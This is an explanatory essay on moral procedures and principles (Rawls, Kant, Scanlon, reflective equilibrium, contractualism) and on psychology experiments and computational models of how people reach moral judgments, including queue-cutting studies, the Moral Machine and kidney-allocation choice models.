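Gambling is an example of pure procedural justice. Suppose four friends start with $100 each and make a series of fair bets, freely and without cheating. One of them may end up with all $400. There is no independent standard for how the money should be divided, so the result is fair, or at least not unfair, because fair bets led to it. A lottery works the same way. If a hospital tosses a coin between two patients with equal claims to a kidney, the only reason to give it to the winner rather than the other patient is that she won the toss.

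Rawls adds that a pure procedure makes a result fair only if people actually carry it out. Any division of the $400 could have resulted from fair bets, so if that possibility were enough, one friend could take all the money and call it fair. Likewise, the hospital could not skip the toss and choose its favourite patient because the coin might have landed that way.

Asking whether lying is wrong seems more like asking whether a defendant is guilty than like placing a bet, since most people assume there is an answer to discover. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes two reasons for thinking that moral questions have right answers. One is that moral facts exist independently of the procedures used to find them, and good procedures track those facts. The other, which she prefers, is that there is a correct way to answer the questions.

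### Kant's test and the lying promise

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on maxims they could will as universal laws. A maxim is a personal policy that specifies an act, the circumstances and the purpose. In his lectures on Kant, Rawls set out this test as a procedure with four steps. Suppose a man needs money and is thinking of borrowing it by making a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep.

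1. He states his maxim honestly: "When I need money and can't repay it, I will make a false promise to repay, in order to get the money."
2. He turns the maxim into a rule for everyone.
3. He imagines that everyone follows the rule, as if it were a law of nature.
4. He works out what the world would be like once this law had taken full effect.

He then asks whether he could still intend to act on his maxim in that world, and whether he could want to live there. He couldn't intend to act on it, because lenders would know that people in need make false promises, so they wouldn't believe his. A policy of never helping anyone fails on the second question. People could live in a world where everyone followed it, but he couldn't want to live there, since he might need help himself.

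In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985), Korsgaard argues that a man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it faces a practical contradiction. He is counting on the promise to get him the money while willing a world where promises don't get anyone money. The test doesn't depend on whether his lie will destroy trust in lending or how much harm it does, so the verdict would be the same if the lender were too rich to notice the loss.

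The verdict depends on how he states the maxim. If it applied only to people with his name who borrow on a Tuesday in March, everyone could follow it and lenders would still trust promises. The usual reply is that he must state the maxim honestly, and the day of the week has nothing to do with why he wants to lie. This restriction is reasonable, but applying it takes judgement, as did deciding which details of the guest's cake belonged in the outcome. Korsgaard's reading also has trouble with a man who wants to kill an enemy out of revenge. His plan could still work if everyone took revenge, so the case against it has to rest on whether he could want to live in such a world.

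### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. To apply this test, we compare the strongest objection any one person has to permitting the act with the strongest any one person has to forbidding it.

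In Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Suppose he would lose 100,000 units of welfare if left there, and each of 10 million viewers would lose 1 unit if the match were interrupted. The viewers' total loss is a hundred times his, so a utility function that adds up welfare ranks leaving him there above rescuing him. Scanlon compares Jones's loss with a single viewer's loss, so on his view the station must rescue Jones however many people are watching.

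Critics object that leaving Jones there is wrong because he is in agony, and that talk of principles adds nothing. Contractualists can reply that agony alone doesn't settle the matter, since nobody would have to rescue him at the cost of their own life. We also need to know how to weigh his pain against other people's losses. The idea that we must be able to justify our acts to each person explains fairly well why we should compare the losses one by one instead of adding them up, although someone who already thinks adding is wrong may not need the explanation.

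Nobody actually gathers everyone together to apply Scanlon's test, and Rawls's procedure is also imaginary. In his "original position", people agree on principles of justice without knowing their place in society. *A Theory of Justice* argues that their agreements are fair because the starting point is fair, and notes that Kant's original agreement was hypothetical too.

The stronger claim about imaginary procedures depends on whether they have a single result. Rawls's point that people must carry out a pure procedure applies when the procedure could have more than one result. A coin has to be tossed, for example, because it can land either way. If an imaginary procedure could have only one result, nobody needs to run it, just as a sum has an answer even if nobody works it out. If it could have several, the fact that it might have led to a particular principle doesn't justify that principle,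 just as an untossed coin doesn't justify giving someone a kidney.

### Revising principles and judgements together

Reflective equilibrium is a procedure that starts from what people already believe. Beisbart and Brun (2024) explain in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference, and Rawls later named it and introduced it into ethics. As Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe it in *Reflective equilibrium*, you start with your views on a topic and try to systematise them in a theory or a few principles. Where the two conflict, you adjust one or the other until they fit. The initial views can be general as well as particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality".

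*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model of reflective equilibrium in which an agent alternately revises her theory and her commitments. DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects* lists three aims that can conflict: the theory should account for the commitments, the theory should be systematic, and the commitments should stay faithful to the original ones. The model combines these aims in a weighted sum.

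In a much simplified version, Ann starts with five judgements about lies. She thinks it is wrong to lie to a customer, a court or a friend who is lending her money, but fine to lie to a murderer looking for his victim or to an aunt about a disappointing present. She is considering two principles, and we can score each by the share of her judgements it matches and by its simplicity, which is 1 if it has no exceptions and 0.5 if it has one.

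| | Every lie is wrong | A lie is wrong unless it protects someone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgements matched | 0.6 | 1 |
| Simplicity | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score if matching has weight 0.4 and simplicity 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Score if matching has weight 0.5 and simplicity 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

With equal weights of 0.4, Ann adopts the principle that every lie is wrong. She then reconsiders her judgements, where faithfulness has a weight of 0.2. Changing her mind about the murderer and the aunt would raise the share of judgements matched from 0.6 to 1, which would add 0.16 to the weighted total, while the loss of faithfulness would subtract 0.08. So she changes her mind about both and then has no reason to change anything else. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, she adopts the principle with the exception and keeps all her original judgements.

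Ann's revisions must eventually stop, because each one raises the total score and the number of combinations of principles and judgements is finite. DebateLab@KIT reports that the full model also always reaches a fixed point. So this procedure is itself a form of maximising, but it scores sets of beliefs instead of outcomes, and the result can depend on weights that someone has to choose.

### Is the procedure rigged?

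Rawls openly adjusted the original position so that its results would fit people's firmest judgements about justice. Reviewing *A Theory of Justice* in 1973, Hare complained that this made the correctness of Rawls's theory depend on whether his readers agreed with him. If we choose a procedure partly because it condemns slavery, it is hard to maintain that the procedure is what makes slavery wrong.

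One reply is that we can use easy cases to choose a procedure and then let it correct us in harder ones. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with obvious differences between hot and cold, but they now trust a thermometer over a hand that has just been in snow. This is a good defence of using the procedure, but temperature doesn't depend on thermometers, so the analogy supports only the claim that procedures help us find what is right, not that they settle it.

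Anyone who claims that a procedure can settle what is right needs a reason to accept the procedure that doesn't depend on its answers. In his lectures on Kant, Rawls said that the procedure is based on the idea of people as free and equal, and as both reasonable and rational, and isn't the product of another procedure. This seems a better reply, but it means that at least one moral idea comes from outside the procedure. Gambling also relies on a moral idea from outside, since the bets can't determine that cheating is unfair.

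### What if there are several end points?

Ann's two sets of weights led her to opposite views about lying to a murderer. Different people may also reach different views. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community whose members were each guaranteed to reach equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult for them to converge on a small number of shared views.

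Some philosophers propose a more demanding procedure. They say that what is valuable for Ann is whatever she would value if she knew all the facts and could reflect on them for as long as she liked. This procedure allows her to be mistaken about her own values, and it doesn't assume that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes. But the result may depend on the order she learns things in. If she nurses dying patients before she reads Kant, she may reach different principles than if she nurses them afterwards, even though she ends up with the same information.

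Someone then has to decide which version of the procedure counts. If Ann decides now, she may be undecided or choose badly. If we ask what she would choose after ideal reflection, we need to know which kind of reflection is ideal, which is what we were trying to find out. Her approval of the process afterwards wouldn't be enough, because people can approve of having been brainwashed.

There is little evidence that all reasonable versions would converge if they ran for long enough, though they might. A more cautious reply is to accept only the conclusions they share. For example, Ann might reach different views about white lies under different versions but condemn torture for fun under all of them. The donor who couldn't compare literacy with longer life did something similar, preferring one option to another only when every acceptable utility function ranked it higher. On this view, reflection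 settles some moral questions and leaves others open. People who have to act on an open question can then hold a vote or toss a coin, but as Rawls pointed out, they have to actually hold the vote or toss the coin.

### Can anyone write morality down?

Particularists doubt that principles, however carefully revised, can capture what a morally competent person knows. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that mechanically applying any set of rules, however subtle, would in some cases strike a good person as wrong. In his view, she knows what kindness requires because she sees what matters in each situation, and no formula can replace this.

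Jonathan Dancy argues that a fact can be a reason in one case and not in another. If you borrow a book from someone, that is normally a reason to return it to him. But if you learn that he stole it from a library, the fact that you borrowed it from him may be no reason at all to give it back.

If Dancy is right, neither a tally nor a weighted sum with fixed weights can be a complete account of ethics, because each gives a consideration the same weight in every case. But a utility function can include interactions, so that having borrowed the book counts as a reason to return it only if the lender had a right to it. Principles can include such conditions too, as Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006). Dancy's point about reasons is therefore compatible with both utility functions and principles. McDowell's claim is a more serious objection to them, because it implies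 that any list of conditions will be incomplete.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to particularists in 2000 that people learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They argued that there must be some pattern in those cases, or nobody could learn the words. This is a strong argument that a pattern exists, but people may still be unable to state it, just as they can recognise a friend's face without being able to describe it precisely. So particularists may be right about written codes and explicit utility functions, but people may still reach their verdicts by a procedure they can't describe.

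### Rules as shortcuts to agreement

An incomplete moral rule can still be useful, and we can ask what it approximates. Baron judged everyday moral rules by how well they served people's goals overall. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) proposes that many of these rules approximate what the people affected would agree to if they could all bargain under ideal conditions. Negotiating every decision would take too long, so people rely on quicker substitutes. Levine and colleagues offer this as a theory of how people make moral judgements, and don't claim that it explains all of them.

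They illustrate ideal bargaining with a solution the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide 10 tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree.

| Tokens for the first person | Gain to the first | Gain to the second | Total | Product |
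|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $20 | $20 | 0 |
| 3 | $3 | $14 | $17 | 42 |
| 5 | $5 | $10 | $15 | 50 |
| 7 | $7 | $6 | $13 | 42 |

The total is highest when the second person gets everything, but the first has no reason to agree to that. The product is highest when they get 5 tokens each. If the tokens were worth $4 each to the second person, every product would double, and an equal split would still give the highest product. So Nash's solution doesn't need a common scale for comparing two people's utilities, which preferences alone can't provide.

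Levine and colleagues suggest that people can save effort both in how they bargain and in what they agree to. Instead of negotiating, someone can imagine what the other person would say, as when she wonders whether a colleague would mind if she took a granola bar from his desk. Relying on past agreements takes even less effort. Instead of settling each case separately, people can also agree on how much weight to give each other's welfare, or on rules such as who picks up the children on Wednesdays. On this view, weighing welfare and following rules are both ways to reach agreement with less effort.

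Promises fit this account well. Suppose Ann has promised to help Bob move house, but a stranger would benefit slightly more from her help. Maximising total welfare would mean breaking the promise, but most people think she should keep it unless Bob releases her, or would if she could ask. A rule may therefore serve its purpose without maximising welfare. This weakens the argument that such rules are misapplied heuristics, but not in every case. Parents who refuse a vaccine that would lower their child's overall risk of death still seem to be making a mistake, because anyone bargaining on the child's behalf would choose the lower risk.

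Lieder, Cheung and Maier point out in *What is Morality for?* that other moral theories can be adapted to limited resources in the same way. People's use of shortcuts doesn't show what those shortcuts approximate, so the theory has to be tested on cases where agreement and welfare diverge. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory has difficulty explaining common judgements about animals and about people who don't exist yet.

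Bargaining power is a more basic problem. Suppose a factory owner and a worker can produce $100 a day together. The owner would make $40 without this worker, and the worker would have nothing without the job. Nash's solution gives the owner $70 and the worker $30, so that each gains $30 from the deal. If the owner could make $80 without the worker, the worker's share would fall to $10. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people think it wrong to exploit someone who has no better option, even if he agrees. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people about two such "rational" solutions. Over 80% considered one of them immoral, and a plurality said the same of the other.

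Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that the difficulty comes from treating two traditions as one. Contractarians, following Thomas Hobbes, think of morality as a bargain between self-interested people. Contractualists such as Scanlon ask what people could justify to each other. By that standard, a worker could reasonably reject a principle that allows an owner to profit from the worker's desperation.

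Levine and colleagues suggest that equal treatment may be easier to explain if people bargain over general rules for the whole society, without knowing whether they will be owners or workers. This is close to Rawls's original position. But this bargain can lead to different wages from one between people who know their positions, and neither can settle which bargain people should respect. Those who prefer the bargain over general rules usually do so because they already think desperation shouldn't lower anyone's pay.

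## What do experiments show about how people reach moral judgments?

The claim that moral rules are shortcuts to a calculation, or to an agreement, is partly a claim about psychology. Psychologists have tested such claims in much the same way for about 25 years. They describe a series of cases, ask people to judge each one, and look for the rule or formula that best reproduces the answers.

### Fast rules and slow calculation

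The best-known account is Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. Greene thinks people have a fast, automatic way of judging, which works like a rule against harming others, and a slower, deliberate way, which compares an act's good and bad consequences. In 2001, he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas about a runaway trolley that would kill five people. Most people would divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although both acts kill one to save five. Areas of the brain associated with emotion were more active when people considered cases like the footbridge.

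In 2008, Greene's group gave people a distracting task while they judged moral dilemmas. The distraction slowed judgments in favour of sacrificing one person to save several, but not judgments against it, as we would expect if only the first kind needs deliberate calculation. However, the distraction didn't change how often people gave each answer.

In 2013, Fiery Cushman proposed a different division, in which one system assigns value to acts themselves, based on past experience, and the other assigns value to the outcomes a person expects. Research on animal learning shows the same contrast. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing when it is no longer hungry, because pressing has become valuable in itself. In a 2012 study by Cushman and colleagues, volunteers who pretended to hurt someone, for example by hitting a fake leg with a hammer, had a stronger bodily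 stress response than volunteers who only watched. They all knew that nobody would get hurt, so those who pretended seemed averse to the act itself.

Both theories describe a mixture of rules and calculation. But in Cushman's theory, the rule-like part of moral judgment may also use scores, such as a large negative value for hitting people. A utility function could then represent both systems only if it counted the act itself as part of the outcome, as with Ann's lie in the rule against lying.

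### When may someone jump a queue?

Neither theory explains in much detail how people decide that a rule has an exception. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, studied this with the familiar rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online in 2020 and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined waiting at a deli, outside a bathroom or at airport security, and judged whether various people could go ahead of the others. The study used 25 cases in all.

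The table shows the approximate share of participants who accepted cutting in line in some of these cases. It also shows whether the person cutting wanted the line's main service, which was buying something at the deli or getting through security at the airport.

| Who wants to cut in | Wants the main service? | Share who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar | Yes | 89% |
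| Customer who dropped his soup spoon | No | 85% |
| Passenger whose flight leaves in 20 minutes | Yes | 59% |
| Customer who wants more tap water | No | 56% |
| Customer who wants another soda | Yes | 31% |
| Customer with questions about a catering order for next week | No | 31% |
| Customer who wants a sandwich | Yes | 21% |
| Passenger whose flight leaves in 3 hours | Yes | 19% |

If everyone had applied a simple ban on cutting in, nobody would have accepted any of these. A slightly better rule is that people may cut in if they don't want the main service. This rule explains the difference between tap water and soda, but it wrongly predicts people's judgments about the diabetic customer and the catering order.

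Awad and colleagues think the intermediate percentages suggest that people were doing something more sophisticated than following a simple rule. The percentages alone don't show this, because each person answered only yes or no. Suppose ten people each have a fixed limit on the delay they will accept: one minute for the first person, two for the second, and so on up to ten. Nine of them will accept a 2-minute delay, six a 5-minute delay and two a 9-minute delay. The share who accept falls steadily as the delay grows, as if people were weighing up the delay, although each of them is using a simple cutoff.

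The participants also rated how each case would affect the first, middle and last person in line, everyone in line combined, and the person cutting in. They rated how likely the case was to come up, and how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in the same situation cut in. This last question resembles Kant's test, and psychologists call it universalisation. Its ratings correlated most strongly with people's verdicts. Half the participants gave their ratings before their verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no significant difference in any of the 25 cases.

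The benefit to the person cutting in had no significant effect, so Awad and colleagues conclude that people generally considered only the cost to others. This seems too strong, because many more people accepted the diabetic customer than the customer who wanted a sandwich. The researchers tested for the effect by comparing participants who gave different ratings to the same customer. Their result therefore means that people who thought the sugar would help the diabetic more were no more willing to let him through, not that his need was irrelevant. His need may also have influenced the universalisation ratings, since few customers are in his situation and letting all of them go first would cost the others little.

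### A vote among considerations

Awad and colleagues then built a model to predict each person's verdicts from six of the seven ratings, leaving out the benefit to the person cutting in. For each rating, the simpler version of the model finds other participants who gave a similar rating in the same case and counts their majority verdict as one vote. The prediction is the verdict with the most votes, and the usual verdict for that location breaks ties.

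This is a form of tallying, because each rating that favours cutting in counts as one vote, however strongly it does so. But a tally can still give some considerations more weight than others. Here welfare has four votes and universalisation has one, because four of the six ratings are about the welfare of people in the line and participants gave similar answers to them.

The model was right on 78.7% of the answers that the researchers had set aside for testing. This tied with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, although the paper presents its model as better than the competition. Another method that combines decision trees scored 76.5%, and two other methods scored about 71–72%. Matching XGBoost is still impressive for a simple vote, and it supports the idea that people's verdicts can come from a tally. However, the researchers didn't test a plain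 weighted sum of the ratings, so the comparison doesn't show whether a tally fits better than a utility function.

### Imagining that everyone did it

A second queueing experiment did use a weighted sum. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Tan and colleagues (2023) made 39 short videos of a game in which eight characters stand in line to collect water, then one leaves the line and heads straight for the water. They asked 49 people to rate how morally acceptable leaving the line was, from −50 to 50, and excluded 10 who failed control questions.

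In an earlier study, *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) told participants what would happen if everyone did the same thing. For example, the fish in a lake might die out once seven people used a new kind of hook. Kwon and colleagues gave no such information, so participants had to imagine what would happen if everyone left the line. Kwon and colleagues calculated that outcome with a computer simulation in which all eight characters take the shortest path to the water and get in each other's way.

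In one video, a character sneaks onto a narrow path ahead of the others. This slightly reduces the group's total time and hardly harms anybody, but participants still thought it was wrong. In the simulation, the path jams when everyone tries this, and they all finish later.

The researchers tried to predict the average verdict on each video with a weighted sum of five measures. Four described what happened in the video: total time saved, places lost in the order of finishing, time lost by those who were delayed, and inequality between the first and last to finish. The fifth was the total time saved or lost in a simulation where everyone leaves the line. The correlation between the predictions and the average verdicts was 0.89 with all five measures and 0.84 without the simulation. This is evidence that people consider universalisation as well as consequences, but weaker evidence that they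 add the two up, because averaging verdicts across people can hide cutoffs that individuals use.

Kwon and colleagues analysed each participant separately. Universalisation had a significant effect on the verdicts of 64% of participants, places lost had one for 59%, and total time saved had one for 51%. Every participant found leaving the line acceptable in at least some videos, so nobody treated the rule as absolute.

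These results fit a utility function in the sense that the model scores options by a weighted sum, and verdicts rise and fall with that sum. But a function that scores only the actual consequences of leaving the line would leave out one of the terms, which describes a world that nobody expects to exist.

People also differ in how strictly they apply rules. *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* tested whether people put more effort into imagined bargaining, or working out what others would agree to, when the stakes are high. A strict rule best described about a third of the participants throughout, and imagined bargaining best described another third, so a single formula fitted to everyone could easily fail to describe any individual.

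### Civilians and soldiers

The best evidence for something like a utility function in moral intuition comes from dilemmas that allow a compromise. In trolley cases, people can only kill one person or let five die, so it is hard to tell whether they are balancing two values or obeying one of them. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues used a wartime dilemma in which sacrificing civilians would save soldiers (*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, 2022). Participants saw the dilemma repeatedly, with different numbers of lives at stake, and said each time whether it was morally right to sacrifice none of the civilians, all of them or some number in between.

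Many people chose compromises. More surprisingly, their judgments satisfied the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a demanding consistency test from economics that rules out certain loops in people's choices.

Suppose one dilemma involves 10 civilians, and each civilian sacrificed saves 2 soldiers. Someone sacrifices 2 civilians, which spares 8 civilians and 4 soldiers. She could have spared 4 civilians and 12 soldiers instead. A second dilemma involves 20 civilians, and saving each soldier requires 2 civilian deaths. She sacrifices 16 civilians, which spares 4 civilians and 8 soldiers, although she could have spared 8 civilians and 6 soldiers.

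Her first choice suggests that sparing 8 civilians and 4 soldiers is at least as good as sparing 4 civilians and 12 soldiers, which is clearly better than sparing 4 civilians and 8 soldiers. Her second choice suggests that sparing 4 civilians and 8 soldiers is at least as good as sparing 8 civilians and 6 soldiers, which is clearly better than sparing 8 civilians and 4 soldiers. She has therefore treated each of the outcomes she chose as better than the other, so no function that gives a higher score for sparing more people can match both choices.

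The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices of this type contain no such loops if and only if they all fit some utility function that gives higher values to more of each good. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have a moral trade-off system, which weighs conflicting values against each other and produces an intuition about the right balance.

Greene replied that the dual-process theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that this missed their point, which was that the compromises were consistent. If each compromise came from a struggle between an emotional ban on killing and a cool calculation, there would be no reason to expect them to be consistent with one another.

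This is a good objection to the idea of a simple struggle between emotion and reason, but consistency isn't good evidence that people are weighing anything. Someone could follow the rule "always sacrifice half the civilians". They would spare 5 civilians and 10 soldiers in the first dilemma, and 10 civilians and 5 soldiers in the second. These choices maximise the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers spared. The product is 50 in both cases, and sacrificing one civilian more or fewer in the first dilemma would reduce it to 48. The rule maximises this product for any number of civilians and any number of soldiers saved per civilian sacrificed, as long as no soldiers survive without a sacrifice. So a person using this crude rule would pass the test perfectly, as would someone who never sacrifices a civilian.

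To distinguish weighing from the half-and-half rule, we would have to check whether people sacrifice a larger share of the civilians when each death saves more soldiers. Even if they do, they might be following a slightly more complicated rule. Guzmán and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence that a utility function can describe many people's intuitions about this dilemma, but much weaker evidence about how people arrive at those intuitions.

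### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In a typical case, the car can carry on and kill three elderly pedestrians crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the child and two adults inside it. By October 2017, the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, modelled these answers with a utility function. They first described the characters by abstract features, such as being old, female or a doctor. Two old men and an old woman, for instance, count as three on the feature "old". Each respondent has a weight for every feature, and the utility of an outcome is the weighted sum over the people it saves. The chance of swerving then depends on the difference between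 the two utilities:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(swerve) − u(stay)))

If the outcomes have equal utility, the chance is 50%. It rises to about 73% if swerving is better by 1 and about 95% if it is better by 3. The formula allows for people who usually choose the better outcome by their own weights but sometimes don't.

A session on the website has only 13 dilemmas, which is too few to estimate one person's weights for 18 features. Kim and colleagues therefore treated each person's weights as variations on the average for a group, such as a country. If most people in the group strongly favour saving children, the model's starting estimate is that a new respondent probably does too, and this is revised if her answers suggest otherwise. The model also estimates which weights tend to go together, which can be used to infer, for example, that someone who puts a high value on infants probably puts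 a high value on pregnant women.

They tested this on 130,000 answers from 10,000 people, using samples of up to 128 people. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The predictions were more accurate when they added people and when the model used abstract features, individual weights and information about the group. But the three alternatives they compared it with were also utility functions, so the test shows which kind of utility function works best, not whether people use one.

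Kim and colleagues offer response times as further evidence. Among 1,727 American respondents, people took longer on average when the model predicted a nearly 50% chance that they would swerve. This makes sense if people weigh the two sides and find close decisions harder. But someone who tallies would also have trouble with a tie, and someone who checks one feature at a time would take longer when the first feature didn't decide the case.

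Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths extended this kind of model in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020). They trained a neural network on the Moral Machine data to predict people's choices as well as possible, without trying to explain them. Then they looked for the dilemmas where a simple utility model differed most from the network. This worked better than comparing the model with the raw answers, which contain so much random variation that the largest errors may be due only to chance.

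These differences led them to add terms for combinations of features, so that one fact about a character could change how much another mattered. By repeating the process, they got a model that people could still understand and that predicted choices nearly as well as the network. Their work suggests that fixed weights for separate features miss systematic patterns in people's choices. It also shows how flexible a utility function is, since they could repair each failure by adding another term.

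### Twenty interviews about kidneys

Researchers can also ask people how they decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public online in 2024 for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). They showed each person pairs of patients who needed a kidney and asked which of the two should get it, why, and which facts about the patients mattered.

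People described several methods. Some ranked the patients' features by importance, some dropped features to make the decision easier, and some gave patients points for each fact in their favour. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or treated a feature non-linearly in some other way. For example, some cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Four people changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision.

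The thresholds are evidence against a plain weighted sum, in which a third dependent adds as much as the first, but not against utility functions in general. A function can give 1 point to anyone with dependents and 0 to everyone else, or give each extra year of life less weight than the last. The four people who changed their minds are a bigger problem for the assumption that the function is fixed before a person considers a case, because they seemed to be working out what mattered as they went along.

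Interviews can also mislead. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often give inaccurate explanations of what influenced their judgments. Someone who says she counted points may have had a feeling about patient B and then thought of reasons for it. A sample of 20 people is enough to show that such methods exist, but too small to estimate how common they are. It therefore makes sense to check whether people's choices show the thresholds they describe.

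### Fitting the kidney choices

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), an overlapping group of researchers, tried to do this with a two-stage model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. In the first stage, the decision-maker edits each feature of the two patients, perhaps by ignoring it, applying a threshold, or giving each further unit less weight. In the second, she combines the edited features and picks a patient. How she edits one feature can depend on another. For example, life years might matter only for patients without dependents. The researchers estimated the editing rules from each person's choices instead of fixing them in advance, and assumed only that more of a feature always counts in the same direction.

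The data came from two earlier studies, in which 15 and 40 people chose between two patients at a time. In the first study, the patients differed in number of dependents, life years gained, alcoholic drinks per day and crimes committed. In the second, they differed in elderly dependents, life years gained, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity.

The researchers also created five simulated decision-makers who used heuristics that people had described in the interviews, and had each make 1,000 choices. One used the same tally as the hospital in the kidney example at the start, except that a random number made its choices less predictable. A patient who was ahead by one point got the kidney about 84% of the time.

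For each decision-maker, Cousins and colleagues fitted the models to 70% of the choices and used them to predict the rest, repeating this 20 times. The table shows the average share of correct predictions for the two-stage model and three of the others they tried. The logistic model computes a plain weighted sum and turns it into a probability with the same formula Kim and colleagues used.

| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated users of heuristics |
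|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | .90 | .90 | .89 |
| Logistic model | .90 | .89 | .85 |
| Neural network | .89 | .86 | .87 |
| Decision tree | .83 | .79 | .82 |

On the real choices, the two-stage model was no better than the weighted sum in the first study and one percentage point better in the second. The standard deviations were around five or six points, so a one-point difference means very little. On the simulated choices, its lead was only four points, even though all the simulated decision-makers used heuristics.

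The decision tree looks most like a pure procedure, because it reaches a verdict through a series of yes/no questions, like the doctors' tree for heart attack patients. It did worst of the four on the real choices. But it also did badly on the simulated choices, where heuristics were certainly used, so its poor result isn't evidence that real people don't use them.

### Why a weighted sum predicts so well

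A weighted sum can predict a person's choices well even if she never adds anything up, because different methods usually favour the same patient. Suppose patients have 0, 1 or 2 dependents, and one person counts them while another asks only whether there are any. Of the nine possible combinations for two patients, the two methods agree in the three where the patients have equal numbers and the four where only one has any dependents. They differ in the other two, where one patient has 1 dependent and the other has 2. Even then, the patients' other features will often determine the choice.

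The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued more generally in 1979 that even a weighted sum with crude weights can predict surprisingly well when it is clear whether each feature should raise or lower the prediction. We should therefore expect a weighted sum to fit people's judgments well, whatever method they are using.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, which also limits how accurate any model can be. The two-stage model predicted 76% of the choices made by the simulated user of the tally, the logistic model 74% and the decision tree 68%. Even someone who knew the tally exactly would mispredict many choices because of the random number. When randomness limits the best possible score and a weighted sum already comes close to it, the correct model can't do much better.

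So accuracy on ordinary cases hardly separates a weighted sum from a heuristic. Cousins and colleagues' main argument for their two-stage model is that it reveals more about how a person decides. For one participant in the first study, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for the logistic model and 70% for the decision tree. The two-stage and logistic models both indicated that this person mostly ignored past crimes. But the two-stage model also indicated that a patient's first dependent mattered much more than a second, and that life years mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The logistic model cannot represent either pattern, because it gives every feature a single fixed weight. The decision tree showed both patterns, but it did not show that past crimes hardly mattered.

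These are plausible rules, and they resemble what people said in the interviews. But a lead of two points is weak evidence that this participant was following them. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that user studies still need to test whether people understand and trust these models. Researchers could show participants the rules the model found for them, mixed with rules it found for other people, and ask them to pick out their own. They could also deliberately choose pairs of patients on which the models disagree, since a random selection contains few of them. For example, the two patients could be identical except that one has one dependent and the other has three.

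### The heuristic model still ends in scores

Cousins and colleagues wanted to represent heuristics, but their model's final step subtracts one patient's score from the other's. They derive this subtraction from assumptions about the chance that a person picks one option over another.

The first assumption is that the order in which the options appear makes no difference. As long as we can list the options, this assumption alone lets us express any pattern of choices as a function of the difference between two scores. But the result is as empty as the trivial utility function, because the scores only serve to label the pairs of options. For example, someone's preferences might form a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors. If we give rock a score of 1, paper 2 and scissors 4, then paper minus rock is 1, scissors minus paper is 2, and scissors minus rock is 3. Each pair has its own difference,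 so we can stipulate that the higher score wins when the difference is 1 or 2 and loses when it is 3.

The second assumption is that the chance of picking A over C depends only on the chance of picking A over B and the chance of picking B over C. With a further technical condition, this guarantees that each option has a score and that people are always more likely to pick the option with the higher score. Their choices therefore can't form a loop in which they usually pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. For example, if someone picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, then under the curve Kim and colleagues used, they must pick A over C 88% of the time.

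The paper emphasises that these assumptions are weaker than the classical ones, and that the second doesn't by itself imply a single underlying utility function. But all three together do imply one, in the sense that a single set of scores determines which option a person is more likely to choose. The thresholds and other editing rules help determine those scores, so on this model people use heuristics and also have a utility function.

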